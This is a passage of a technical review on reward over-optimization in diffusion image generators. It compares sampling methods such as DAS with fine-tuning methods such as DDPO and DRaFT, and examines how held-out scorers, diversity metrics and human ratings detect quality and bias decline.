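Kim and colleagues compared DAS with fine-tuned models and plain reward guidance, using either the LAION aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the target. They trained and tested on different prompts from the same source, a list of animals for the aesthetic score and HPDv2 for PickScore. Each plot has the target score on the horizontal axis and, as a check, HPS v2, ImageReward, LPIPS or CLIP entropy on the vertical axis.

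DDPO and AlignProp reached high target scores but had low held-out scores and low diversity. AlignProp is closely related to DRaFT and also sends the scorer's gradient back through the sampler. Three guidance methods, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD, produced varied samples with good held-out scores but raised the target score much less. DAS scored high on both axes. With PickScore as the target, it beat the fine-tuned models on every measure, including PickScore. TDPO, a variant of DDPO designed to prevent over-optimization, still over-optimized the aesthetic score and raised PickScore only a little.

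By the end of its 200 training epochs, AlignProp mostly produced unrecognizable images, even with a KL penalty, so Kim and colleagues used checkpoints from before the collapse. This leaves out AlignProp's worst results, but it shows the method at only one stopping point. A still earlier checkpoint would have had a lower target score and probably better held-out scores, though the plots don't show how much better. They also ran each guidance method at only one strength, so stronger guidance might have raised the target scores.

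DAS had two advantages that the plots don't show. It used the scorer on the test prompts, while the fine-tuned models had to generalize from their training prompts. It also ran 16 particles, while a fine-tuned model needs only one ordinary sampling run per image.

On SDXL, DAS was compared with Diffusion-DPO, which trains on pairs of images that people have ranked and never optimizes a scorer directly. Diffusion-DPO's score on PickScore, the target reward, was 0.23, about the same as the base model's, while DAS scored 0.25. On the held-out ImageReward, Diffusion-DPO scored 1.24, compared with 0.82 for the base model and 1.40 for DAS. Because Diffusion-DPO barely raised PickScore, the result provides little evidence about over-optimization, but it shows that training on preferences can raise a held-out score considerably.

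Neither method over-optimized when the target was a small JPEG file. DDPO cut the average size from 116 to 84 kilobytes, and DAS cut it to 71. For both methods, CLIPScore stayed at 0.26 and LPIPS fell from 0.66 to 0.62. DDPO can therefore make progress on a target without the damage seen with the aesthetic score.

Kim and colleagues also included fine-tuned models when they varied the weighting between the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. For both DDPO and AlignProp, they tuned one model on each score, then averaged the two models' LoRA weights in different proportions. They also tuned models directly on an equal mixture of the scores. DAS had the best trade-off between the two scores, and tuning on the mixture was no better than averaging the weights. For the prompt about classic cars and a dog, the tuned models left the dog out of some images. Because both scores were targets, this comparison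 measures how well each method balances two objectives, with no held-out check on either.

### Nearly equal scores from 1,024 queries

The online test in the DAS paper is its most informative comparison because the methods ended with similar target scores. Each method learned a substitute scorer from 1,024 queries. SEIKO, an existing method, fine-tunes the diffusion model on the substitute after each batch of queries, while DAS leaves the model unchanged. Both add a bonus for images whose substitute scores are uncertain. The "UCB" versions compute this uncertainty from a linear model, and the "Bootstrap" versions use disagreement among several networks.

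| Method | Aesthetic (target) | Held-out HPS v2 | Held-out ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

SEIKO-UCB scored 0.11 points higher than DAS-UCB on the target but 1.56 points lower on ImageReward. DAS-Bootstrap did better than SEIKO-Bootstrap on every measure in the table. A slightly higher target score therefore can't explain SEIKO's poor held-out results.

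A stronger nominal tilt probably can't explain them either. In each round, SEIKO penalizes distance from the base model with weight α and distance from the previous round's model with weight β. If the substitute scorer stays fixed and training is perfect, the tilt strength changes from one round to the next according to

λ_new = (1 + β·λ_old)/(α + β)

With α = β = 0.005, λ rises from 0 to 100, 150 and 175, and approaches 200. That limit is 1/α, which is DAS's target tilt from the start, so SEIKO's target tilt is never stronger than DAS's at the same α. If both used the same α, the damage came from how SEIKO trained the model, not from its stated target.

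### DAS and DRaFT at the same aesthetic score

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* provides a check by a different group. It introduces DAV, which alternates between search and training. The search uses the current model to find high-scoring images, using the scorer's gradient and choosing among four candidates at each denoising step. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those images. A variant, DAV-KL, also penalizes moving away from the base model.

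The experiments used 40 animal prompts, the aesthetic predictor as the target and three random seeds. The table gives means, with standard deviations over seeds in parentheses.

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | Held-out ImageReward | LPIPS across all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DDPO | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| TDPO | 6.78 (0.28) | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.39 (0.10) |
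| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.04) |
| DAS | 7.22 (0.01) | 1.07 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 (0.04) | 1.13 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.01) |
| DAV | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.53 (0.03) |

DAS and DRaFT tie on the target score, so we can compare their other metrics at the same score. DAS was 0.88 points ahead on ImageReward, but DRaFT's three runs varied so much that the gap is only about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few runs. The LPIPS gap is much more convincing, at about eight standard errors. DDPO's ImageReward varied even more than DRaFT's, so its average of 0.27 is not very informative. As in the DAS paper, the fine-tuned baselines come from checkpoints chosen before collapse, at epoch 40 of 100 for DRaFT and epoch 400 of 500 for DDPO.

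The LPIPS column can't show whether DAS returned near-copies here, as it did in the later rerun. The column averages over all pairs of images, including pairs from different prompts. With 32 images for each of 40 prompts, only 2.4% of the pairs share a prompt. If DAS had returned 32 identical images for each prompt, the average would have fallen by only about 2%.

The numbers support Kim and colleagues' ranking of DAS above DDPO, DRaFT and TDPO, but not a general rule that fine-tuning over-optimizes and sampling doesn't. DAV, a fine-tuning method, had an aesthetic score 0.82 points higher than that of DAS, and its ImageReward stayed close to the base model's, though its images were less varied. Each DAV search tilts the current model again, as in reward-weighted regression, so a weaker nominal tilt doesn't explain these scores. Lowering α raised DAV's aesthetic score, but very low values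 led to over-optimization, with lower ImageReward, CLIPScore and diversity.

Fine-tuning and search can also be combined for higher scores. Running DAV's search on the trained DAV model raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, with an ImageReward of 0.91. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models tuned with Diffusion-DPO. Search with the untuned model beat ordinary sampling from the tuned one, and search with the tuned model did better still.

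### The mode-seeking argument

Kim and colleagues blame the failures of fine-tuning on mode-seeking. A mode is a separate region of high probability, such as one style or composition. Maximizing the objective J from the first section is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p_λ), where q is the fine-tuned model's distribution. This divergence averages log(q/p_λ) over the images that q generates. Images that q never generates add nothing to the average, even if they are common under p_λ. The forward divergence, KL(p_λ‖q), averages over images from p_λ and becomes infinite if q leaves any of them out. *TMPO* (2026) gives this contrast as a reason to train with forward KL, which DAV's training step also uses.

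Reverse KL penalizes missing modes only lightly. Suppose q reproduces a share s of the target distribution and omits the rest. Each image it keeps is 1/s times as probable under q as under p_λ, so the reverse KL is log(1/s). Omitting half of the target gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and omitting 99% gives 4.6 nats. The objective multiplies this penalty by α. At α = 0.01, which DAS used for the aesthetic score, omitting 99% of the target lowers J by 0.046, the same as a 0.046-point drop in the mean aesthetic score. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose most of its variety with almost no effect on its objective.

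The optimum itself is p_λ, which gives some probability to every image the base model can make, so it has no missing modes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns scorers for step-by-step reasoning, states this as a general result for finite sets of options. A fully converged KL-regularized fine-tune would therefore sample from the same distribution as an ideal version of DAS, including any exploits.

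A model close enough to the optimum in either forward or reverse KL keeps the large modes, because Pinsker's inequality applies to both. If either divergence is 0.02 nats, no mode's probability can be off by more than √(0.02/2), or 0.1, though training may not get that close in practice. *TMPO* uses the inequality to derive a diversity guarantee for forward KL and says that reverse KL can't offer one, but the same argument gives a guarantee for reverse KL.

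Kim and colleagues tested this by training a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussian clusters, then adding a reward that favoured points near a line. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation both covered only some of the high-reward clusters. Plain guidance produced samples with low rewards. DAS covered all the clusters and came closest to the target distribution.

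In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, Kim and colleagues minimized the same reverse KL in four ways, starting from either the pretrained network or random weights, and using either an ordinary network or one that also received the gradient of the target's log-density. Only the network that started from random weights and received the gradient found every cluster. Since all four had the same objective, reverse KL alone can't explain the missing clusters. They suggest that a pretrained network is more prone to collapse because at first it can generate only what it learned in pretraining. This remedy isn't practical for images, because starting from random weights would discard the base model.

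Mode-seeking also doesn't explain the low held-out scores. A model that kept only some of the target's modes would still draw images from the target distribution. If it kept modes regardless of quality, its average held-out score would be about the same as the target's. AlignProp's unrecognizable images therefore need another explanation, such as training that followed the scorer's gradient to images outside the target's main modes.

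### Bias from the starting noise

Ordinary KL-regularized training doesn't aim at exactly p_λ, because it leaves the starting noise unchanged, as Denker and colleagues also noted. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) works out the resulting bias. For each starting noise z, the best fine-tuned model tilts only the images that can follow from that z:

p(x|z)·exp(λ·r(x))/Z(z)

Z(z) is the average of exp(λ·r) over those images. Suppose half of the starting noises have Z = 3 and the other half have Z = 1. The tilted distribution would draw 75% of its images from the first half, but the fine-tuned model still draws 50% from each.

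The difference disappears if the sampler adds so much noise that the finished image no longer depends on z. *Adjoint Matching* derives a noise schedule with this property and calls it memoryless. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that this schedule requires very large noise in the early steps, which can weaken the reward's influence on training, and that programmers have to cap the noise. Sampling and fine-tuning therefore share a target in theory, but real training runs only approximately meet the required conditions.

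### Mixing the base and fine-tuned models

Most fine-tuned models have one fixed strength, which makes it hard to compare them with a sampler whose α can vary. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, propose a way to adjust the strength after training. Their method, Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG), runs both models at every denoising step and combines their predictions:

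(1 − w)·v_base + w·v_tuned

Setting w = 0 gives the base model, and w = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values above 1 go further in the direction of training. Annealed guidance also mixes the two models, but it changes the proportions during sampling and never goes beyond the fine-tuned model.

Jin and colleagues argue that w acts on the KL coefficient. Near the end of sampling, the combined prediction points toward higher values of p(x)^(1−w)·p_tuned(x)^w. If the fine-tuned model has converged to p(x)·exp(r(x)/α)/Z, this product is proportional to

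p(x)·exp(w·r(x)/α)

This is the tilted distribution with KL coefficient α/w. Doubling w would then have the same effect as doubling λ.

They checked this on a one-dimensional mixture of two clusters, centred at −2.5 and 2.5, with reward 0.1x and α = 0.3. The right-hand cluster has 30% of the probability under the base model. By the formula, it should have about 70% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2. The samples closely matched the predicted curves at each w tested, but this is an easy case because the reward rises gently and has no exploits.

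Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence isn't exact. Adding noise to the product of two distributions doesn't give the product of the two noisy distributions, so the combined prediction is slightly wrong during the earlier steps. The derivation also assumes the fine-tuned model has converged on an objective with a KL penalty, which excludes basic DDPO and DRaFT. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each image relative to others for the same prompt, has an optimum of a different form.

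The best sweep for over-optimization used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after GRPO training on PickScore, so it falls outside the derivation.

| w | PickScore (target) | Held-out ImageReward | Held-out aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.75 | 0.99 | 5.97 |
| 1 | 23.29 | 1.40 | 6.45 |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 1.40 | 6.54 |
| 2.2 | 23.58 | 1.39 | 6.64 |

Above w = 1, PickScore and the aesthetic score rose slowly while ImageReward stayed flat, so this curve shows no clear over-optimization. For a model trained to render text, however, the aesthetic score fell steadily, starting at the smallest w tested. It was 5.40 at w = 0, 5.20 at w = 1 and 5.00 at w = 2.8, while accuracy rose from 54% to 89% and 93%.

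One result suggests that w stops behaving like a tilt at large values. For a DDPO model trained to produce larger JPEG files, average file size relative to the base model was 1.35 at w = 1, 1.43 at w = 1.6 and 1.37 at w = 3. Under exact tilting, the mean target score can't fall as λ grows. The drop is small and comes from 180 images per setting, but if it is real, the mixture is no longer sampling from the tilted distribution at w = 3.

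### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would plot a whole curve for each method. The curve for DAS would come from varying α, and the curve for a fine-tuned model could come from saving checkpoints throughout training or varying w in RLG. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compares two versions of fine-tuning this way. It plots diversity against reward for checkpoints of Stable Diffusion 1.5 saved during training on PickScore, then reports the difference in diversity at equal reward and the difference in reward at equal diversity. Held-out scores could be compared in the same way.

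Matching the KL divergence is harder. For a fine-tuned model with the base model's step variances σₜ², the divergence over whole denoising runs is

Σₜ E‖μ_tuned − μ_base‖²/(2σₜ²)

where the average is over the fine-tuned model's own runs. This is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images, because two different runs can end in the same image. DAS has no equally simple formula, since resampling also changes its distribution. Matching the target score is therefore more practical, with the KL divergence as an additional check where it can be estimated.

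Sampling and fine-tuning should also be compared at the same amount of computation per image, or at least with separate curves for different amounts. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) applies best-of-N to both the base model and the tuned model, with up to 128 samples per prompt. For each N, it finds the highest reward in every subset of N images and averages the results, which uses every sample. But it selects images with the same reward that it reports, so its curves show how far that reward can rise and can't reveal over-optimization.

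*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) separated selecting images from judging them. It compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by GRPO on GenEval, whose reward checks objects, colours, counts and positions. The study used 398 new prompts, chose the base model's settings on separate prompts, and fixed the main test before generating any test images. With a perfect selector, which picks a correct image whenever there is one, the base model needed about 7.5 images to match one from the tuned model. With a practical vision-language model as the selector, its choice from 16 base-model images was still 9.3 percentage points less accurate.

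Bhatnagar also found that the result depended strongly on the prompts. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight base-model images for 52% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, about three base-model images were enough to match one tuned image. The target was accuracy, so these ratios don't carry over to aesthetic scores. But because results can vary this much with the prompts, both methods need to be tested on the same ones. A comparison should also state whether the fine-tuned model was trained on those prompts, because a sampler always optimizes for the prompt it is given.

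The diversity measure has to match how people will use the images. Images from a fine-tuned model are independent of each other, so it doesn't matter whether they come from one batch or several. It does matter for DAS, so an experimenter should measure diversity for each prompt both within a batch and across separate runs.

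## Whether other scorers and human judges can detect the decline

Most of the evidence so far comes from checking one learned scorer against another, which catches some failures. Held-out scores fell sharply when DAS collapsed at λ = 1,000. In *ProxT2I* (2025), tuning on an aesthetic score lowered every other score and ended in virtually identical images for all prompts. But a held-out scorer can reveal only the faults it doesn't share with the target scorer, and tests have found several shared faults. Human ratings would be a better check, but no published study appears to have had people rate images from one sampler at several tilt strengths.

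### Why two scorers can be wrong together

Write the target score as r = m + e and the held-out score as h = m + e′. Here m is everything the two scorers have in common, right or wrong, and e and e′ are their private errors. If m, e and e′ are independent among the base model's images, they stay independent under the tilt, and the covariance formula gives

dE_λ[h]/dλ = Cov_λ(h, r) = Var_λ(m)

A variance is never negative, so the mean held-out score never falls as λ grows, whatever happens to quality.

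Suppose m = q + s, where q is true quality and s is a bonus that both scorers give to saturated colours. Let q and s be normally distributed with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation −0.6, so more saturated images tend to be worse. Each unit of λ then lowers mean quality by 0.2 but raises the mean held-out score by 2.6.

Under exact tilting, the held-out score can fall only if the independence assumption is wrong, for example because the tilt favours exploits that raise the target score but lower the held-out one. A large fall is therefore good evidence of damage, while a rise is much weaker evidence that no damage occurred.

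The popular scorers overlap in architecture and training data. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both start from a CLIP ViT-H/14 network, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) and *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025). The LAION predictor also reads CLIP embeddings. ImageReward uses BLIP, but its training prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts that also supplied prompts for HPS v2.1. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) found that scorers built on CLIP or BLIP agree slightly more with CLIP's own scores than scorers built on a diffusion model do, probably because of these shared origins.

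In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a fault that such scorers could inherit from CLIP. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so details that the caption doesn't mention can lower an image's score. To test this, they had a language model add detail to 360,000 prompts, generated an image from each, and scored it against the original short prompt. CLIP scored the more detailed image above the image people had chosen in Pick-a-Pic only 53% of the time, compared with 58% for ImageReward, 72% for HPS v2 and 75% for PickScore. The dataset was built with the more detailed image as the correct answer, so these figures measure tolerance of detail more directly than agreement with people. They also suggest that training on preferences reduces the fault.

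The scorers' failure to detect malformed objects is more serious. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt. Human annotators had marked one image in each pair as clean and the other as containing artifacts such as duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is no better than chance. The LAION predictor did so in 42% and ImageReward in 68%.

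They also trained Janus-Pro, which isn't a diffusion model, with HPS as the reward. The HPS and LAION aesthetic scores both rose while two measures of prompt fidelity fell and the images became oversaturated and distorted. The training would have appeared to be working if judged by the aesthetic score alone. PickScore showed no consistent trend.

Adding an object detector to the reward helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then built a separate artifact check by optimizing a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 images. When they added it to the HPS reward, a benchmark's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

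### The bias toward strong guidance

Most text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance (CFG). At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_uncond + ω·(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

Setting the guidance scale ω to 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and common settings lie between about 4 and 8. The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt points toward images that fit the prompt more distinctively, so guidance samples approximately from p(x|c)·p(c|x)^(ω−1), where c is the prompt. This is a tilted distribution with log p(c|x) as the reward and λ = ω − 1, though the match is inexact for the same reason as in RLG. Too much guidance oversaturates colours, adds artifacts and reduces diversity.

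*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that preference scorers often fail to detect this damage. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", SDXL's HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the picture got visibly worse. In a sweep over Pick-a-Pic prompts, every metric except PickScore and the LAION aesthetic score rose across the same range.

Part of the rise is a real improvement, because stronger guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely. On OneIG-Bench, a benchmark with separate scores for different abilities, raising ω from 5.5 to 10 increased SDXL's alignment score from 0.564 to 0.594 and lowered its diversity score from 0.440 to 0.404.

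In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. Since the photographs were otherwise unchanged, better prompt fidelity can't explain the result.

The study includes no human ratings, and human judges might have missed the decline because people often like vivid colours too. The evidence that the images got worse comes from the published examples and from FID. On 30,000 captions from the COCO photo collection, raising SDXL's scale from 5.5 to 10.8 increased HPS v2 from 28.7 to 29.2 but worsened FID against real photographs from 13.6 to 14.2.

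The proposed correction, GA-Eval, measures how much extra guidance a sampling method adds in disguise. Let Δε = ε_cond − ε_uncond, and let ε* be the noise estimate that the method actually uses. The effective guidance scale at one step is

ω_e = ⟨ε* − ε_uncond, Δε⟩/‖Δε‖²

GA-Eval calculates a method's effective scale by averaging, over the run, the part of its push that lies along the guidance direction. It then compares the method with plain CFG at that scale. The table covers five methods on SDXL with 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Each cell gives the method's win rate against CFG at 5.5, then at the effective scale.

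| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2 | HPS v3 | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% → 74% | 79% → 67% | 65% → 76% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% → 68% | 55% → 54% | 39% → 53% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% → 59% | 66% → 56% | 64% → 66% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% → 48% | 59% → 49% | 49% → 42% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% → 20% | 44% → 39% | 56% → 51% |

The researchers designed TDG to demonstrate the problem. It beats ordinary guidance on HPS v2, but its advantage disappears against CFG at the matching scale. Z-Sampling keeps a clear lead, so it does more than strengthen guidance. On 3,200 HPD prompts, where chance matters much less, the HPS v2 win rates of the first four methods fell by 16 to 20 points. HPS v3, whose backbone isn't CLIP, shows a similar but usually smaller drop, so changing the backbone doesn't remove the bias.

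APG, which reduces oversaturation, scores lower than ordinary guidance on HPS v2 four times out of five. *Guidance Matters* attributes this to the scorer's bias, but only human ratings could show that APG's images are not worse.

These results affect how to interpret a small gain on a held-out scorer. On DrawBench prompts, raising SDXL's CFG scale from 5.5 to 8.2 added 0.5 points to HPS v2, not much less than the 0.7 points that best-of-four selection added on Z-Image. An experimenter could compute ω_e for a reward-guided sampler in the same way and use CFG at that scale as the baseline. The comparison would not detect oversaturation caused by a push perpendicular to the guidance direction.

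Developers can also address the bias while training the scorer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about five million votes. Random changes to each image's brightness, contrast and saturation during training were meant to make the scorer rely less on those properties. The final reward also includes a separate penalty for known kinds of reward hacking.

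### When HPS v3 and a Gemini judge disagree

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) found that the target scores generally kept rising as reward guidance got stronger. CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ, which measure image quality without a reference image and don't come from preference votes, improved on the unguided baseline and then levelled off, with no visible decline.

Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, found a much sharper disagreement. They left the diffusion model unchanged and trained a language model to choose its settings for each request: the prompt, the negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), the guidance scale and the noise schedule. Each setting could change during denoising. One version used HPS v3 as the training reward. Google's vision-language model Gemini 3 Flash then judged pairs of images on prompt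 fidelity and aesthetics. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties.

The table gives win rates against the default settings after training on HPS v3, first as measured by HPS v3 and then by Gemini.

| Setting learned | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 65.4%, 37.7% | 67.5%, 12.5% |
| Negative prompt | 73.8%, 57.3% | 42.5%, 65.8% |
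| Guidance scale | 63.3%, 42.3% | 65.0%, 47.4% |
| Noise schedule | 47.9%, 52.7% | 65.8%, 57.9% |

The largest disagreement came from rewriting prompts for FLUX.1-dev. HPS v3 rated the new images above the defaults two-thirds of the time, while Gemini preferred them only one time in eight. The language model that rewrote the prompts had learned to drop small but important details from requests in favour of generally attractive pictures. In one example, the request was for a black-and-white film look, but HPS v3 gave 10.95 to a colour image and 9.28 to a black-and-white one. Adversarial pixels can't explain the disagreement, because training could change only the text given to the diffusion model.

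HPS v3 rose while Gemini fell in only four of the eight cases, and one of those falls is within the margin of error of about five points. Both rose for negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and for the noise schedule on FLUX.1-dev. For negative prompts on FLUX.1-dev, training on HPS v3 lowered the HPS v3 win rate, so the optimizer must have failed there.

Human ratings modestly support the Gemini judge's ratings. Thirteen people made 511 comparisons involving a version trained on Gemini's judgments. On ordinary requests, its win rate against default Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 56% in the human ratings and 60% in Gemini's. Nobody rated the version trained on HPS v3, so the 12.5% figure is still based on one model's ratings.

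Ma and colleagues, who developed HPS v3, reported less reward hacking with it than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPS v2 when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations. The two findings are compatible, because HPS v3 may be harder to exploit than older scorers on a weak generator and still score attractive images above accurate ones on a strong generator. Lim and Gandelsman suggest first checking prompt fidelity with a vision-language model and using HPS v3 only to rate aesthetics.

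### Changes to people and to style

Optimizing a score can also change details that the prompt doesn't specify, which prompt-fidelity checks don't test. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues studied this in *Bias at the End of the Score* using ReNO, a method that adjusts a one-step generator's starting noise by following the scorer's gradient. They first found noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then optimized that noise for a scorer, keeping the prompt unchanged. A classifier based on CLIP embeddings labelled the person's perceived race before and after optimization.

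HPS and ImageReward had by far the largest effects. Averaged over the Asian, Black and Latino groups, 89.2% of images changed to White after optimization for HPS and 76.1% after optimization for ImageReward, compared with 36.2% for plain CLIP. Any optimization causes some drift, so the researchers included a control that only added fine detail to the image. The control averaged about 20%, and PickScore and the LAION predictor were close to that.

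Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

When scoring sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest, even with negative descriptions such as "dishonest". The two scorers share this bias despite having different backbones, so ImageReward isn't an independent check on HPS here. The experiments with ReNO used its default strength on three one-step generators, so they don't show how the effect grows with λ.

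Style gets worse in a similar way. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary captions and had a vision-language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that people usually avoid, such as blur, clashing colours or poor lighting. They generated one image from each version of a caption and scored both images against the rewritten version. The table shows how often each scorer gave the better-fitting image the higher score.

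| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPS v3 | 38.1% |

A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers. On a sample of 40 images, it agreed with 18 human raters 92% of the time, excluding ties.

CLIP and BLIP, which have had no preference training, did better than the scorers built on them. CLIP and BLIP could evidently match images to the prompts, so the fault probably comes from the preference data and not from the backbone. HPS v3, the newest scorer and the most accurate on its own test set, did worst. When the prompt specified an angry face and the alternative was a happy one, HPS v3 chose the right image only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

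Fine-tuned generators can pick up the same bias. The test compared how well images generated from the ordinary and rewritten prompts matched the rewritten prompt. With FLUX.1-dev, the image from the rewritten prompt was the better match 56% of the time, compared with 36% for a version tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. But with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rate was nearly the same for the base model (71%) and a version tuned on PickScore (69%).

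### What the diversity measures count

Diversity measures don't depend on a preference scorer, but they answer different questions.

| Measure | What it computes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | average distance between pairs of images, comparing network features position by position | small shifts in position can count as variety |
| DreamSim | average distance between pairs, trained on human similarity judgments | can stay high when rare kinds of image disappear |
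| Truncated CLIP entropy | spread of CLIP embeddings along their main directions | misses variety that CLIP barely registers |
| FID against the base model | difference in the means and covariances of image features | mixes a change of style with a loss of variety |
| Recall against the base model | share of base-model images that lie close to the new model's images | also counts a change of style as a loss |
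| Spectral distance | difference in the spread of features along their main directions | ignores where the images have moved |

The last three can rank two models in opposite orders. For two sets of features with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, FID is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The spectral distance of Jena and colleagues is the sum of squared differences between corresponding eigenvalues of Σ₁ and Σ₂. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base model. A tuned model that moves the mean to 2 and keeps the standard deviation has an FID of 4 and a spectral distance of 0. Another that keeps the mean but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 has an FID of 0.64 and a spectral distance of 0.92. The second model has lost most of its variety, yet by FID it is much closer to the base model than the first.

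Jena and colleagues also define a version that compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues. It gives directions with little variation as much weight as those with a lot, so it can detect a loss of fine variety that barely affects the first version.

Any of these measures can mislead if it is computed on the wrong group of images. Suppose the base model draws a prompt in eight equally common compositions. Images with different compositions are a distance of 1 apart, and images that share one are 0.1 apart. Four independent images are then 0.89 apart on average. If a particle sampler fills each batch with copies of one particle, the images within a batch are only 0.1 apart on average. But if each run settles on a random composition, a group made of one image from each of several runs again has an average distance of 0.89.

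Pooling images from many batches hides the near-duplicates within each batch almost as well, because few pairs come from the same batch. A user would see near-duplicates when receiving four images at once, but full variety when collecting one image a day.

*Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) used FK steering to design small antibodies. Steering narrowed the range of structures within a run, but independent runs produced distinct ones.

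None of the measures shows which kind of variety has been lost. A batch of portraits can still have a high average distance after every face has changed to the same race, because the poses, clothes and backgrounds still vary.

### What people have rated

Jena and colleagues ran the largest human study of over-optimization in this literature, with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. It compared annealed importance guidance with unpenalized DRaFT on two base models and two target scorers. For each vote, participants saw nine images from each method for the same prompt, drawn at random from 50 and in shuffled order. They could choose either method, or call the two equal, on diversity, quality and prompt fidelity.

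Annealed guidance clearly won on diversity and quality without losing prompt fidelity, and this held for all four combinations of model and scorer. A few people cast far more votes than others, but weighting participants equally barely changed the results.

Showing nine images together was a good choice because people can't see a loss of diversity in a single image. It may also have affected the quality votes, since a page of near-identical pictures could seem worse than any one of them alone. The study compared two methods but didn't include the base model or vary the optimization strength. It therefore shows that people notice the damage from unrestrained fine-tuning, but not how much optimization it takes before they notice.

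Other human studies vary the scorer. *HPSv3++*, which introduces a successor to HPS v3, compares two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, one trained with each scorer but otherwise in the same way. Twelve annotators compared the results for 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The human votes on TextNorm likewise compared scorers at one stopping point.

Visual inspection over a range of strengths is the nearest substitute. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) varied the weight on guidance from a preference-tuned model, using versions of SDXL tuned for 300 to 2,000 steps. Larger weights generally raised the reward but made the images look less natural, and past some threshold the images became chaotic. This matches the expected shape of a Goodhart curve, but the researchers judged it from sample images and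 did not report how often other people would agree.

Even a well-run human evaluation across a range of reward strengths could miss part of the decline if raters chose only which image they liked more. Preference scorers were trained on quick choices of that kind, and the people who made them may themselves have favoured strong colours and conventional beauty. Asking separately about realism, prompt fidelity and variety would make the ratings a more independent check.
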